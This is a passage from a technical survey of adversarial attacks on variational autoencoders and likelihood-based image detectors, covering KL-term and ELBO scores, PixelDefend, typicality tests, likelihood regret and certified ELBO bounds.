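
μ·Δ + ½‖Δ‖²

The pullback metric gives the same displacement distance for perturbations δ and −δ, but switching between them reverses Δ and flips the sign of μ·Δ. An attacker who only wants to move the code as far as possible therefore has two equally good perturbations, and one will usually have a smaller effect on the KL term. If the move is perpendicular to μ, the KL term rises by ½‖Δ‖², which is why large moves in random directions tend to raise it.

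The last row of the table is the difficult case for a detector because the KL term falls even though the mean has moved away from the prior's centre. The encoder has also become less certain, and the wider spread lowers the term by more than the shift in the mean raises it. An encoder that extracted no information from an input might return the prior itself, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. The KL term would then be zero, the best possible score. Rejecting unusually low values as well as high ones would catch that extreme case, but not a move of the mean to −1, or an attack that raises the contributions of some coordinates and lowers others by similar amounts.

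*Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018) mentions a simpler score for finding anomalies, the log-density of the code under the prior, as an alternative to reconstruction error. This score ignores the spread, so an uncertain encoder doesn't lower it, but it still can't distinguish μ = 1 from μ = −1.

### Common under the prior, rare among real images

The usual explanation for why attacks on VAEs work is that they push latent codes into regions where the decoder has had little training. Khan and Storkey trace these regions to a conflict in the training objective. Accurate reconstruction favours narrow encoder distributions, while the KL term pulls them towards the much wider prior, and the compromise leaves gaps. If attacked codes land in these gaps, a measure of how rare a code is should detect them, but whether it does depends on which distribution defines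 "rare".

The aggregate posterior is the distribution of latent codes across the training data, obtained by averaging the encoder distributions of all the training images. The KL term compares an input's encoder distribution only with the prior, which can differ greatly from the aggregate posterior.

Suppose a single latent coordinate separates two classes, with codes clustered around −1.5 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in each cluster. At 0, in the gap between the clusters, the density of the aggregate posterior is about 134,000 times lower than at the centre of either cluster, while the density of the prior is about three times higher. If an attack moves a code from 1.5 to 0 with σ fixed at 0.1, the KL term falls from 2.93 to 1.81 nats, even though the encoder maps almost no real images to that region.

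High dimensions produce a similar problem at the origin. The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at its centre, but in 64 dimensions nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about 8, because the squared coordinates sum to about 64. Fewer than one draw in a billion falls within a distance of 4. If the aggregate posterior matches the prior's variance and the encoder uses σ = 0.1 throughout, the average KL term is about 147 nats. An attacked image with its mean at the origin would have a KL term of about 116 nats, well below average, even though its code is unlike that of any training image.

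An attack on unused latent coordinates can also be hard to see in the total KL. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a VAE with 128 latent coordinates on Fashion-MNIST, and its KL term averaged 15.1 nats on test images. A coordinate with σ = 0.1 adds at least 1.81 nats, so an image with the average KL can have at most eight coordinates that precise, and most of the 128 must carry little information. In a coordinate that the model never uses, the encoder gives every clean image a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. An attack that moves this mean to 2 adds 2 nats, which is easy to miss because the total varies from image to image. A detector that checked each mean against its usual range would flag the shift.

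How often attacked codes land in gaps is less clear than the explanation suggests. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, tested a related hypothesis on MNIST. For a clean image x, they compared log p(x|z) + log p(z) at the clean code and at the attacked code, and found that attacked codes tended to have lower posterior density. (They then used random sampling steps to move those codes back towards likelier ones.) But p(x|z) depends on how well the code reproduces the clean image, so a code in the middle of another digit's cluster would also score badly because it decodes to the wrong digit. The test therefore shows that attacked codes tend to fit the clean image poorly, but not whether they lie in gaps.

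*Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), which describes a VAE-based detector, gives nearly the opposite account. In this account, the VAE forces the codes of adversarial examples towards the distribution of normal codes, and the mismatch appears as a large reconstruction error instead. If that is right, the KL term should be about the same for adversarial inputs as for normal ones.

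### Copying the code of another image

An attacker can avoid the gaps by aiming for a code that a real image already has, as in the latent-space attack described earlier. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, developed an early version. They searched for a change d that minimises

D(altered image, target) + C‖d‖

where D is the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images, and C sets the price of a visible change. They also kept every pixel within its valid range. Attacking the decoder's output directly had only made the reconstructions blurry.

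They ran the attack on 25 pairs of images from MNIST and from SVHN, with 100 values of C for each pair. Changes as small as those that fool a classifier had almost no effect on the reconstructions. Larger changes brought the reconstruction closer to the target almost in proportion to their size, until the two latent codes matched and further change brought it no closer. For some pairs, tuning C by hand gave an altered image that still resembled the original while its reconstruction approached the target.

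A perfect match gives the altered image the same KL term as the target, so the attacker can choose a target with a mid-range value, and any wrong class contains plenty of those. An attack that stops early may also go undetected. In the 64-dimensional example, two unrelated codes are nearly perpendicular, with a squared length of about 63 each. Halfway along the straight line between them, the squared length is about 32. If the spread stays the same, the KL term at that point is about 16 nats lower than at either end, so a half-finished attack would look safer than either genuine image.

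Some attacks keep the KL term small even when no detector checks it. Willetts and colleagues describe an output attack that raises the ELBO of the target image, computed with codes drawn for the altered image. That ELBO includes the altered image's KL term, so the attack keeps that term small. Kos and colleagues had tested a similar attack, built on the VAE's training loss, against a VAE-GAN, which is a VAE trained together with a second network that judges whether images look real. On SVHN, this attack was much weaker than matching codes. With the same target image, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros when the attack matched codes, compared with about 5 when it used the training loss.

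A VAE that resists attacks on its latent code may still be vulnerable to attacks on its output, so testing only latent attacks can overstate its resistance. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, scored resistance from 0 to 100 by plotting how close the reconstruction came to the target for each amount of change to the input. A score near 100 means the attack achieved very little. A simple VAE scored between 19 and 31 against latent attacks. DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds its picture in steps and attends to one region at a time, scored between 91 and 97 with 16 steps. Against attacks on the output, DRAW's score fell to 69 on MNIST, 34 on SVHN and 40 on CelebA.

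Attacks on hierarchical VAEs leave a defender more usable information. These models have several levels of latent codes, from coarse features down to fine details. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE, a deep model of this kind trained on CelebA, by altering images to match a target face's codes at the top levels only. The altered images had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, but their reconstructions took on the target's hairstyle, smile and face orientation.

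Kuzina and colleagues also scored these images with a variant of the ELBO that takes some of the codes from the prior instead of the encoder. The attacked images scored worse than the real ones no matter how many levels of codes came from the prior. In a hierarchical model, each level's prior depends on the codes above it. Copying the target's coarse code therefore shifts the lower-level priors toward the target's fine details, while the image still contains the original's. This mismatch may raise the KL term at the lower levels, but we can't tell from the score, which also includes reconstruction. Few studies have measured the KL term alone under attack.

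### Measuring distance to a class instead

A detector can close the gap between class clusters by comparing each code with the centre of a class instead of the centre of a single prior. Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, built this into the model. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class. On MNIST, the latent space has ten dimensions, and the centre for each digit has a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest. The encoder outputs only a mean. The noise around it has a fixed variance, 1/3000 for MNIST, so the encoder can't lower its score by becoming less certain. The training loss for an image x with label y is

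‖x − g(f(x) + noise)‖² + α‖f(x) − m(y)‖²

where f is the encoder, g the decoder, m(y) the centre for the correct class, and α a weight that balances the two parts. The squared distance to the centre does the job of the KL term.

At test time, the nearest centre gives the label. The model rejects the input if its code is too far from that centre or if its reconstruction error is too large. The distance threshold is comparable to three standard deviations in one dimension. In the example with clusters at −1.5 and 1.5, a code at 0 is now 1.5 away from the nearest centre, and the detector would reject it. A code that an attack has moved from 1.5 to −1.5 still matches the wrong class perfectly. The model has to detect that attack by its reconstruction error, since the decoder will produce an image of the wrong class. A separately trained classifier lacks this link between the label and the decoded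 image.

On clean MNIST digits, the model with both thresholds labelled 97.97% correctly, got 0.22% wrong and rejected 1.81%. On SVHN, the figures were 92.80%, 4.58% and 2.62%. Ghosh and colleagues attacked the MNIST encoder with the fast gradient sign method, using a range of perturbation sizes. The share of wrong labels peaked at 3.89% and then fell as larger changes triggered rejections. The model rejected every image produced by stronger iterative attacks, which were run with default settings on MNIST, SVHN and COIL-100 (photographs of 100 objects). According to Ghosh and colleagues, these attacks fooled the encoder but were detected by the reconstruction error, so the rejections did not come from the latent distance.

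They also tested an attacker who knows the encoder, the decoder and both thresholds. The attack minimises the size of the change, the reconstruction error and the distance to the centre of a chosen wrong class, with steep penalties for exceeding either threshold. They took 100 images from each class of MNIST and SVHN, tried every other class as the target, and reported no successful attacks.

The attack's zero success rate on SVHN is questionable because the model mislabels and accepts 4.58% of clean SVHN images. About 46 of 1,000 random images should therefore have counted as failures before any attack. Either the test left such images out, or the attack was too weak to preserve mistakes the model was already making. Either way, the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against a better attacker.

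The detector worked much less well when Ghosh and colleagues let the encoder's variance vary, as in an ordinary VAE, instead of fixing it. The rejection rate stayed low and the error rate rose with the attack budget. They attribute this to blurrier reconstructions, which required a looser threshold on the reconstruction error, the term that had contributed most to detection.

Distance to a cluster can also be measured without a VAE. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) fits a mixture of Gaussians in a classifier's internal representation and rejects inputs that lie far from every benign class. *Def-VAE* (Li, Wu and Yan, 2025) uses a VAE to learn a latent representation from clean data alone, identifies adversarial inputs from that representation, and then works out their original class. It reports high success rates on several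 data sets and attacks without retraining the classifier. As with MagNet, training without examples of attacks is convenient, but it does not by itself make the system robust to an attacker who optimises against the latent representation.

A detector can also work well when the classifier has failed completely. In *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020) trained a VAE and a classifier on its code, heavily penalizing any departure of the KL term from a chosen value. In one MNIST configuration, an iterative attack with a budget of 0.3 per pixel reduced classification accuracy from 94% to under 5%, while the reported detection accuracy was 98.8%. In one Fashion-MNIST configuration, an attack with a budget of 0.1 reduced classification accuracy from 76% to 3%, and detection accuracy was 85%. They recommend using the decoder for detection, again because an attack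 on the classifier disturbs the reconstruction. The KL term might also be a better signal when it is held near one value for every clean image, since any shift would stand out more.

### Making the code harder to move

A defender can also try to prevent the displacement. The simplest way is to train a β-VAE, a model whose training objective multiplies the KL term by a weight β greater than 1. The heavier weight encourages wider encoder distributions. Willetts and colleagues explain that this should help because an encoder with almost no noise can behave like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes stand for unrelated pictures. With more noise, each image occupies a larger patch of the latent space, the patches overlap, and the decoder has to turn nearby codes into similar pictures.

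Khan and Storkey trained 50 models on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with values of β from 0.01 to 10. As β rose, the largest eigenvalue of the pullback metric fell, and attacks needed larger steps to do the same damage. Their other score, an entropy of the eigenvalues, is harder to interpret. They treat a low value as a sign that all directions are about equally sensitive, but if the eigenvalues are scaled to sum to 1, entropy is highest when they are equal.

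Raising β makes the model fit the data less well. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues found that raising β from 1 to 10 on Fashion-MNIST cut the average KL term from 15.1 to 3.9 nats and lowered the estimated log-likelihood by 16.7 nats. At high β, the encoder's distributions for the clean and attacked images were closer together, but attacks still worked, because the reconstruction looked more like the target than like the original.

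Part of the apparent improvement may come from the distance measure, a symmetric KL divergence between the two encoder distributions, which shrinks when those distributions get wider. If σ grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the same displacement of 2 gives a divergence of 8 nats instead of 200. The decoder may still produce the wrong image, because the code has moved just as far.

Willetts and colleagues penalise a narrower quantity, the total correlation, which is the KL divergence from the aggregate posterior to the product of its marginals. It is zero when the coordinates are independent across the data set. On CelebA, this penalty produced wider encoder distributions than a β-VAE with the same weight, and it harmed the model less. In their hierarchical version, the Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder receives the codes from every level, because adding the penalty to a simple chain of levels did not help. The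 decoder in such a chain receives only the lowest level, so an attacker can probably ignore the others.

They also trained classifiers on the latent codes and attacked the VAE by matching each image's code to that of an image with a different label. The accuracies were:

| Model | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
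| Total-correlation penalty | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

The gains under attack are large, though on CIFAR-10 both robust models lose eight or nine points of clean accuracy. However, these attacks targeted the latent code and did not follow the gradient of the classifier applied to it.

Kuzina and colleagues ran that harder test in 2022 on models with one level of codes, using whichever β from 2, 5 and 10 gave the most robust model. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel on MNIST, the classifier's accuracy fell to 8% for an ordinary VAE, 11% for a β-VAE and 5% for one with a total-correlation penalty. When they attacked the encoder with a budget of 0.2, the robust models' reconstructions changed less than the ordinary VAE's on MNIST but more on Fashion-MNIST. Overall, they saw no consistent improvement. They cite earlier theoretical work by Camuto and colleagues,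 who found β-VAEs more robust by a measure of their own, so the disagreement may be partly due to different measures and attacks.

Other training methods address the gaps or the encoder's sensitivity more directly. Khan and Storkey blend pairs of training images and require each blend's code to be the same blend of the two original codes. This lowered the largest eigenvalue without the heavy smoothing of a high β, but it may not fill every gap. Smooth Encoders, a method by Cemgil and colleagues, trains the encoder to give perturbed images nearly the same distribution as the originals. In published results on coloured MNIST digits, one version kept digit accuracy at 87% under a budget of 0.2. But its reported reconstruction error was about five times that of Kuzina and colleagues' ordinary VAE, and Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the original papers because the difference was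 so large.

Losing reconstruction quality matters more for a detector than for a model that only compresses images. In the 2022 experiments, the β-VAE's reconstruction error was 42% higher than the ordinary VAE's on MNIST and 25% higher on Fashion-MNIST. To keep the same false positive rate, a defender must raise the threshold, which makes attacks easier to miss. A heavy KL weight also pulls every clean code towards the prior, so the KL term is less useful for telling inputs apart.

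## The whole ELBO as a likelihood score

A detector that thresholds the whole ELBO needs one limit instead of separate limits for the reconstruction error and the KL term. Unlike either term alone, the ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the input. However, a change in one term can cancel or mask a change in the other, depending on the decoder variance s².

### How the decoder variance weights the terms

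In the linear example on MNIST, a random perturbation added 7.34 to the squared error. The reconstruction term divides the squared error by twice the variance, so this perturbation lowers the ELBO by 3.67 nats if the variance is 1 and by 367 nats if it is 0.01. Moving one latent mean from 1 to 3 raised the KL term by 4 nats. This is about the same size as the reconstruction change at a variance of 1, but about 1% of it at 0.01.

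A model that fits its data well will usually be in the second situation. At the best-fitting variance, 0.01 in the example, the squared error of an average clean digit lowers its ELBO by 392 nats, or half a nat per pixel. If the squared errors of clean digits have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, this alone makes the ELBO vary by about 78 nats between clean digits, which is too much for a change of 4 nats in the KL term to be detectable. Using such a model's ELBO for detection is therefore almost the same as using its reconstruction error.

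Setting the variance to 1 lets the KL term meaningfully affect the score, but an attack can then offset a higher reconstruction error with a lower KL term. For example, moving a code from a cluster at 1.5 into the gap at 0 lowers the KL term by about 1.1 nats, enough to hide an extra squared error of about 2.25. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by setting separate thresholds on the latent distance and the reconstruction error.

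Even ELBOs from different stages of one model's training are not comparable. In Asperti and Trentin's CIFAR-10 runs, the best-fitting variance more than halved between the 50th and 700th passes through the data, so the same extra squared error lowered the ELBO by more than twice as many nats at the end. The defender has to set a new threshold every time the model changes.

### When the encoder is at fault

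The ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by the inference gap, so a poor encoder can lower it even if the input's likelihood is unchanged. Suppose the true posterior p(z|x) for an image has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 64 coordinates, and the encoder matches every standard deviation but misses every mean by 0.1. Each coordinate adds half a nat to the gap, so the ELBO is 32 nats below the log-likelihood. A genuine but unusual photograph could fall below the detection threshold for this reason alone.

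Importance sampling can close a small gap between the ELBO and log p(x). It draws K codes from the encoder's distribution, computes the weight p(x|z)p(z)/q(z|x) for each one, and takes the logarithm of the average weight. The expected result is the ELBO when K = 1 and rises towards log p(x) as K grows. If the encoder's distribution exactly matches the true posterior p(z|x), every weight equals p(x), so drawing more codes doesn't change the result.

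The number of draws needed grows roughly exponentially with the gap. A gap of 4.5 nats takes about 90 draws, and a gap of 32 nats takes about 80 trillion. If the estimate rises by several nats between 1 draw and 1,000, an inaccurate encoder was lowering the ELBO. If it doesn't rise, the encoder may be accurate, or so inaccurate that none of the draws reached the latent codes that contribute most to the likelihood.

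When the gap is large, the defender can instead freeze the decoder and optimise μ and σ directly for this one input, using gradient ascent on the ELBO starting from the encoder's output. Since log p(x) stays fixed, any increase in the ELBO reduces the gap. Some gap may remain, because the true posterior need not be Gaussian and the search can get stuck.

This separates the two causes. If the optimised ELBO is still low, the model probably does assign the input a low likelihood. If it recovers, the encoder's codes were wrong. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) uses the size of the recovery as a detection score.

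### PixelDefend

The best early evidence that adversarial examples have low likelihood came from PixelCNN, a model with no inference gap. It predicts each pixel value from those before it, row by row, and multiplies the predicted probabilities to compute the exact likelihood. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images to test whether attacks fool classifiers by moving images into regions where training data are rare.

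They turned each likelihood into a p-value by ranking it against the training images:

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of training images and T is the number that are no more likely than the input. With 50,000 training images, an input less likely than all of them gets p = 0.00002. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, so rejecting everything below 0.05 would reject about 5% of clean images.

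Attacks with a budget of 8/255 systematically lowered the likelihood, most clearly with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. The effect was smaller for Carlini and Wagner's attack and for DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, but the p-values were still far from uniform.

Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, but it only cut the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 87%. A low likelihood therefore shows that something has disturbed the pixels, but not that the classifier is wrong. A likelihood detector might reject a grainy photograph that the classifier labels correctly.

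*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirmed the detection result with another PixelCNN. It measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a more likely image. Clean test images averaged 3.02. A threshold of 4.68 rejected 1% of clean images and 99.7% of images perturbed by a standard iterative attack with a budget of 8/255. Over an image's 3,072 values, the threshold is about 3,500 nats above the clean average, so these attacks greatly reduced the likelihood.

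The detection rate fell to 0% when the attacker added a weighted negative log-likelihood term to the attack's loss. The resulting images still fooled the classifier, and PixelCNN gave them higher likelihoods than the clean originals. Song and colleagues had noticed this weakness, writing that PixelCNN was "only sensitive in one direction".

PixelDefend is also a purifier. It goes through the image one value at a time and replaces each with the most likely value within 16 intensity levels of the original, given the values already fixed. Song and colleagues chose this greedy search because a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the images less likely. With an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, PixelDefend raised accuracy against the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. The paper's headline improvement, from 32% to 70%, is over the best rival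 defence, and it combines PixelDefend with a classifier trained on adversarial examples.

Song and colleagues gave three reasons to expect that a direct attack on PixelDefend would be hard:

- Gradients vanished on the way back through the long purification process. Ten hours of computing produced 100 attack images, none of which worked.
- Gradient methods had trouble optimising the likelihood at all.
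- The classifier and PixelCNN were trained separately, so the direction that fools one has little to do with the direction that satisfies the other.

The first two reasons are about the attacker's tools, and the 2018 replication got around them with an attack that needs no gradients. The attack shifts the image by a random pattern of plus and minus steps, then by the opposite pattern, and compares the two losses. It averages many comparisons to estimate a slope. This attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 10%, from 75% against an attack prepared on the undefended classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced the original 46% to 9% at about the same budget, and found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

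The third reason supports the opposite conclusion. If two directions are unrelated, a step along one barely affects progress along the other, so an attacker can follow both at once. An image with 3,072 values leaves plenty of room for this.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

A year after PixelDefend, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that likelihood can be misleading even for unattacked images. They trained Glow, an invertible network that also computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension. The house numbers in SVHN, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389, so the log-likelihood of a typical house number was about 2,300 nats higher than that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

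PixelCNN and a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. So did Glow at every stage of training, and an average of five separately trained Glow models. Glow trained on images of clothes also assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. However, a model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this through the spread of the data. They approximate the log-likelihood near the average image by its curvature. If two data sets have the same mean, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is about

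½ Tr( H (S′ − S) )

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p, S is the covariance of the training data and S′ that of the unfamiliar data. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so data with a smaller variance get a higher likelihood. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in every colour channel. The derivation is only exact enough to be useful for a simplified version of Glow, but it makes a prediction that holds for the full one: fading images towards mid-grey raises their likelihood.

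A standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates behaves the same way. Its samples have a squared length of about 3,072. Shrinking a sample by 10% towards the mean reduces the squared length to about 2,488 and raises the log-density by 292 nats, although the Gaussian would almost never generate a point that close to the mean.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison for three models trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are average bits per dimension, so lower means likelier:

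| Images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| One constant colour | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Random noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |

All three models rank smooth images as more likely than real photographs, and noise as less likely. This reconciles the misranking with PixelDefend's results. House numbers are smoother than photographs, so they get a higher likelihood, while standard attacks add fine-grained noise, which lowers it. The score depends mostly on low-level texture and little on what the picture shows.

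The table also suggests that PixelCNN's results may not apply to the ELBO. PixelCNN scores noise 6.60 bits per dimension worse than CIFAR-10 photographs, but the VAE scores it only 1.86 worse. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE's narrow latent code makes it ignore some of the detail that the other models track pixel by pixel. If so, a small perturbation should also be harder to detect with a VAE, which may not reach the 99.7% detection rate even against a standard attack.

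An attacker can exploit the preference for smooth images by using part of the perturbation budget to reduce contrast. Within a budget of 8/255, a pixel value 80 steps from mid-grey can move 10% closer to it. The resulting rise in likelihood may offset some of the drop caused by the part of the perturbation that fools the classifier. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) shifted whole likelihood distributions by adjusting contrast, in both VAEs and flow-based models like Glow.

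### Rejecting scores that are too good

One response to the misranking is to reject inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) bases this on the typical set, the region where nearly all of a model's samples fall. In high dimensions the typical set can exclude the densest point. For example, codes drawn from a 64-dimensional Gaussian almost never fall near its centre, where the density is highest. In line with this, the Glow model that gave SVHN the higher likelihood never generated anything that looked like a house number.

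The test averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and rejects the batch if this average differs from the training images' average by more than a margin. To choose the margin, Nalisnick and colleagues repeatedly drew batches from held-out clean images and recorded how far each batch's average was from the training average.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches with two images and 100% of those with ten, and about 1% of clean batches. With a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, it rejected 37% of MNIST batches with two images and 94% of those with ten. The test fails when the likelihoods of the two datasets coincide, as those of CIFAR-10 and CelebA did under a Glow model trained on CelebA. Choi and colleagues, who found the misranking independently, considered typicality as an explanation for it and decided it was not the crucial factor.

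Testing images in batches is of little use against adversarial examples, because an attacker can submit one altered image among nine unaltered ones, and its score then counts for only a tenth of the average. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) apply a two-sided test to single images, using a flow-based model trained on ImageNet. They report that the test detects adversarial attacks, but that the model is not immune to them. They also cite earlier work in which similar detection succeeded on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10.

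The upper limit doesn't help against a standard attack, because the perturbation lowers the likelihood. It even makes detection slightly weaker. To keep a false positive rate of 1%, the defender has to split it between the two limits, so the lower limit rejects only the 0.5% of clean images with the lowest scores.

The upper limit only slightly constrains an attacker who knows about the detector. In the attack on PixelCNN, some of the images that scored better than their clean originals might have scored high enough to fail a two-sided test. But the attacker can stop raising the likelihood once it reaches an ordinary value, or penalise its distance from the clean average.

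The acceptable range is also much wider for real photographs than the theory suggests. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the log-density of genuine samples has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so a 10% loss of contrast, which changes the log-density by 292 nats, would be easy to detect. But with the PixelCNN above, 1% of clean photographs scored more than 3,500 nats below the average. If a test accepts the other 99%, an attacker can lower a typical photograph's score by thousands of nats and still pass.

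*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) combines a typicality penalty with reconstruction error, so an input with an ordinary likelihood can still score badly if the model reproduces it poorly. For small perturbations, most of the useful signal would come from the reconstruction error, so the combined score would share its limitations.

### Likelihood regret

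The other reply, from Xiao and colleagues, uses the inference gap. They define an input's likelihood regret as how much its ELBO rises when they optimise the trained encoder's output for that input alone. A familiar image should gain little, because training has already fitted the encoder to images like it.

They compared regret with the plain likelihood and with a correction by Serrà and colleagues, which uses the length of the compressed image file to allow for the fact that simple images get higher likelihoods. The VAE was trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROCs for telling its test images from other data:

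| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Regret | Corrected for file size (PNG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 |
| One constant colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.032 |

Regret is the only one of the three scores that does not fail badly on any dataset, though it is mediocre on LSUN and CelebA, whose textures resemble CIFAR-10's. It takes about 0.3 seconds more per image. The decoder has to stay frozen. When Xiao and colleagues optimised it too, the AUROC for SVHN fell to 0.195, because an unfrozen decoder can learn to reproduce any single image.

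The last column shows that the file-size correction fixes the misranking of simple images but makes noise score as *more* normal than real photographs. Noise compresses badly, so its correction is large, and for a VAE it outweighs the drop in likelihood. Since adversarial perturbations look like faint noise, a defender who uses this correction could lose the signal that standard attacks leave.

Xiao and colleagues did not test regret on adversarial examples in these experiments, and whether it should work depends on what the attack targets. If the attack targets the encoder, as when an altered kitten image gets the code of another picture, regret looks well suited. The decoder can still generate a kitten, so optimising the code should restore most of the lost ELBO, and the regret will be large. But the optimisation starts from the wrong code, and if it gets stuck, the regret will be too small.

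Regret may discard the evidence needed to detect an attack on a separate classifier. In the linear example, no code can reproduce the part of the perturbation outside the subspace. At a variance of 0.01, that part lowers the ELBO by 367 nats both before and after the optimisation, and the regret is zero. This is an extreme case, because a linear encoder can give the exact posterior for every input, including pure noise. A real encoder makes mistakes on noise, as the AUROC of 0.994 shows, but that noise covered the full range of pixel values, and a perturbation of 8/255 is far weaker.

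A defender who has run the optimisation could use both the optimised ELBO and the regret. The optimised ELBO would still be low when the decoder can't reproduce the perturbation, and the regret would be high when the attack has caused an encoding error. Neither score would detect an attack on the classifier that stays on the learned surface and is encoded correctly.

### A guaranteed minimum for the ELBO

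Condessa and Kolter trained a VAE so that no perturbation up to a set size can lower its ELBO below a known limit. They establish this limit with interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every quantity in the network that is wide enough to cover all such perturbations. Testing with attacks can't establish the limit, since a stronger attack may exist.

The calculation starts by replacing each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, where ε is the budget. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so its largest output uses the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. Its smallest output uses the opposite ends. For example, if the weights are 2 and −1 and the inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.1 to 0.3, the output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The activation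 functions between layers never decrease, so applying them to both ends gives the new range.

At the end of the encoder, every latent coordinate has a range for μ and a range for σ. The largest possible KL term is easy to find because μ² is largest at one end of the range for μ, and σ² − ln σ² is largest at one end of the range for σ. If μ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and σ is between 0.1 and 0.2, the KL term is largest at μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1, where it equals 2.93 nats.

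A draw of the random noise u turns these ranges into a range for the code z = μ + σu, and the decoder turns that into a range for each reconstructed pixel. The worst reconstruction error puts the input and the reconstruction at opposite ends. If a pixel of 0.8 can move by 0.1 and its reconstruction lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the largest difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which adds 0.09 to the squared error. The guaranteed minimum is then

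−(largest squared error) / (2s²) − (largest KL term) + constant

with the first part averaged over the noise. If this is at least α, then the log-likelihood of every version of the image within the budget is also at least α. In practice the average over the noise comes from a finite number of draws, so the guarantee is as good as that estimate.

The minimum is pessimistic because it assumes that every pixel and every latent coordinate takes its worst value at the same time, which usually no single image could cause. Condessa and Kolter therefore train the VAE to maximise the guaranteed minimum instead of the ELBO, which also narrows the network's ranges.

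They tested the result with projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterative attack, which here tried to lower the ELBO of ten MNIST digits with a budget of 0.1:

| Training | Clean ELBO | ELBO under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | −28.28 | −113.97 | 85.69 |
| Robust, budget 0.01 | −31.10 | −59.08 | 27.98 |
| Robust, budget 0.1 | −41.31 | −50.06 | 8.75 |

Even training for a tenth of the attack's budget removed two-thirds of the drop, and it lowered the ELBO on clean digits by less than 3 nats. Over the whole MNIST test set, the model trained for a budget of 0.1 had an average ELBO of −43.41 and a guaranteed minimum of −54.49, so the guarantee is fairly tight.

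On CIFAR-10 it is much looser. Robust training for the same budget lowered the average clean ELBO from −76.13 to −138.55, and the guaranteed minimum was −296.52. The robust models generated blurry images. The budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but even training for a budget of 0.01 lowered the clean ELBO to −92.74.

The guarantee is what a defender needs against an attacker who wants genuine inputs rejected, for instance to make a service unusable. If a digit's ELBO is guaranteed to be at least −54, no perturbation within the attacker's budget can push it below a rejection threshold of −60.

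But an adversarial example against a classifier is also a genuine image with a small change. If the image has a guaranteed minimum of −54, the detector will accept every version of it within the budget, including those the classifier gets wrong. The detector relies on the ordinary VAE's sensitivity to perturbations, which robust training removes.

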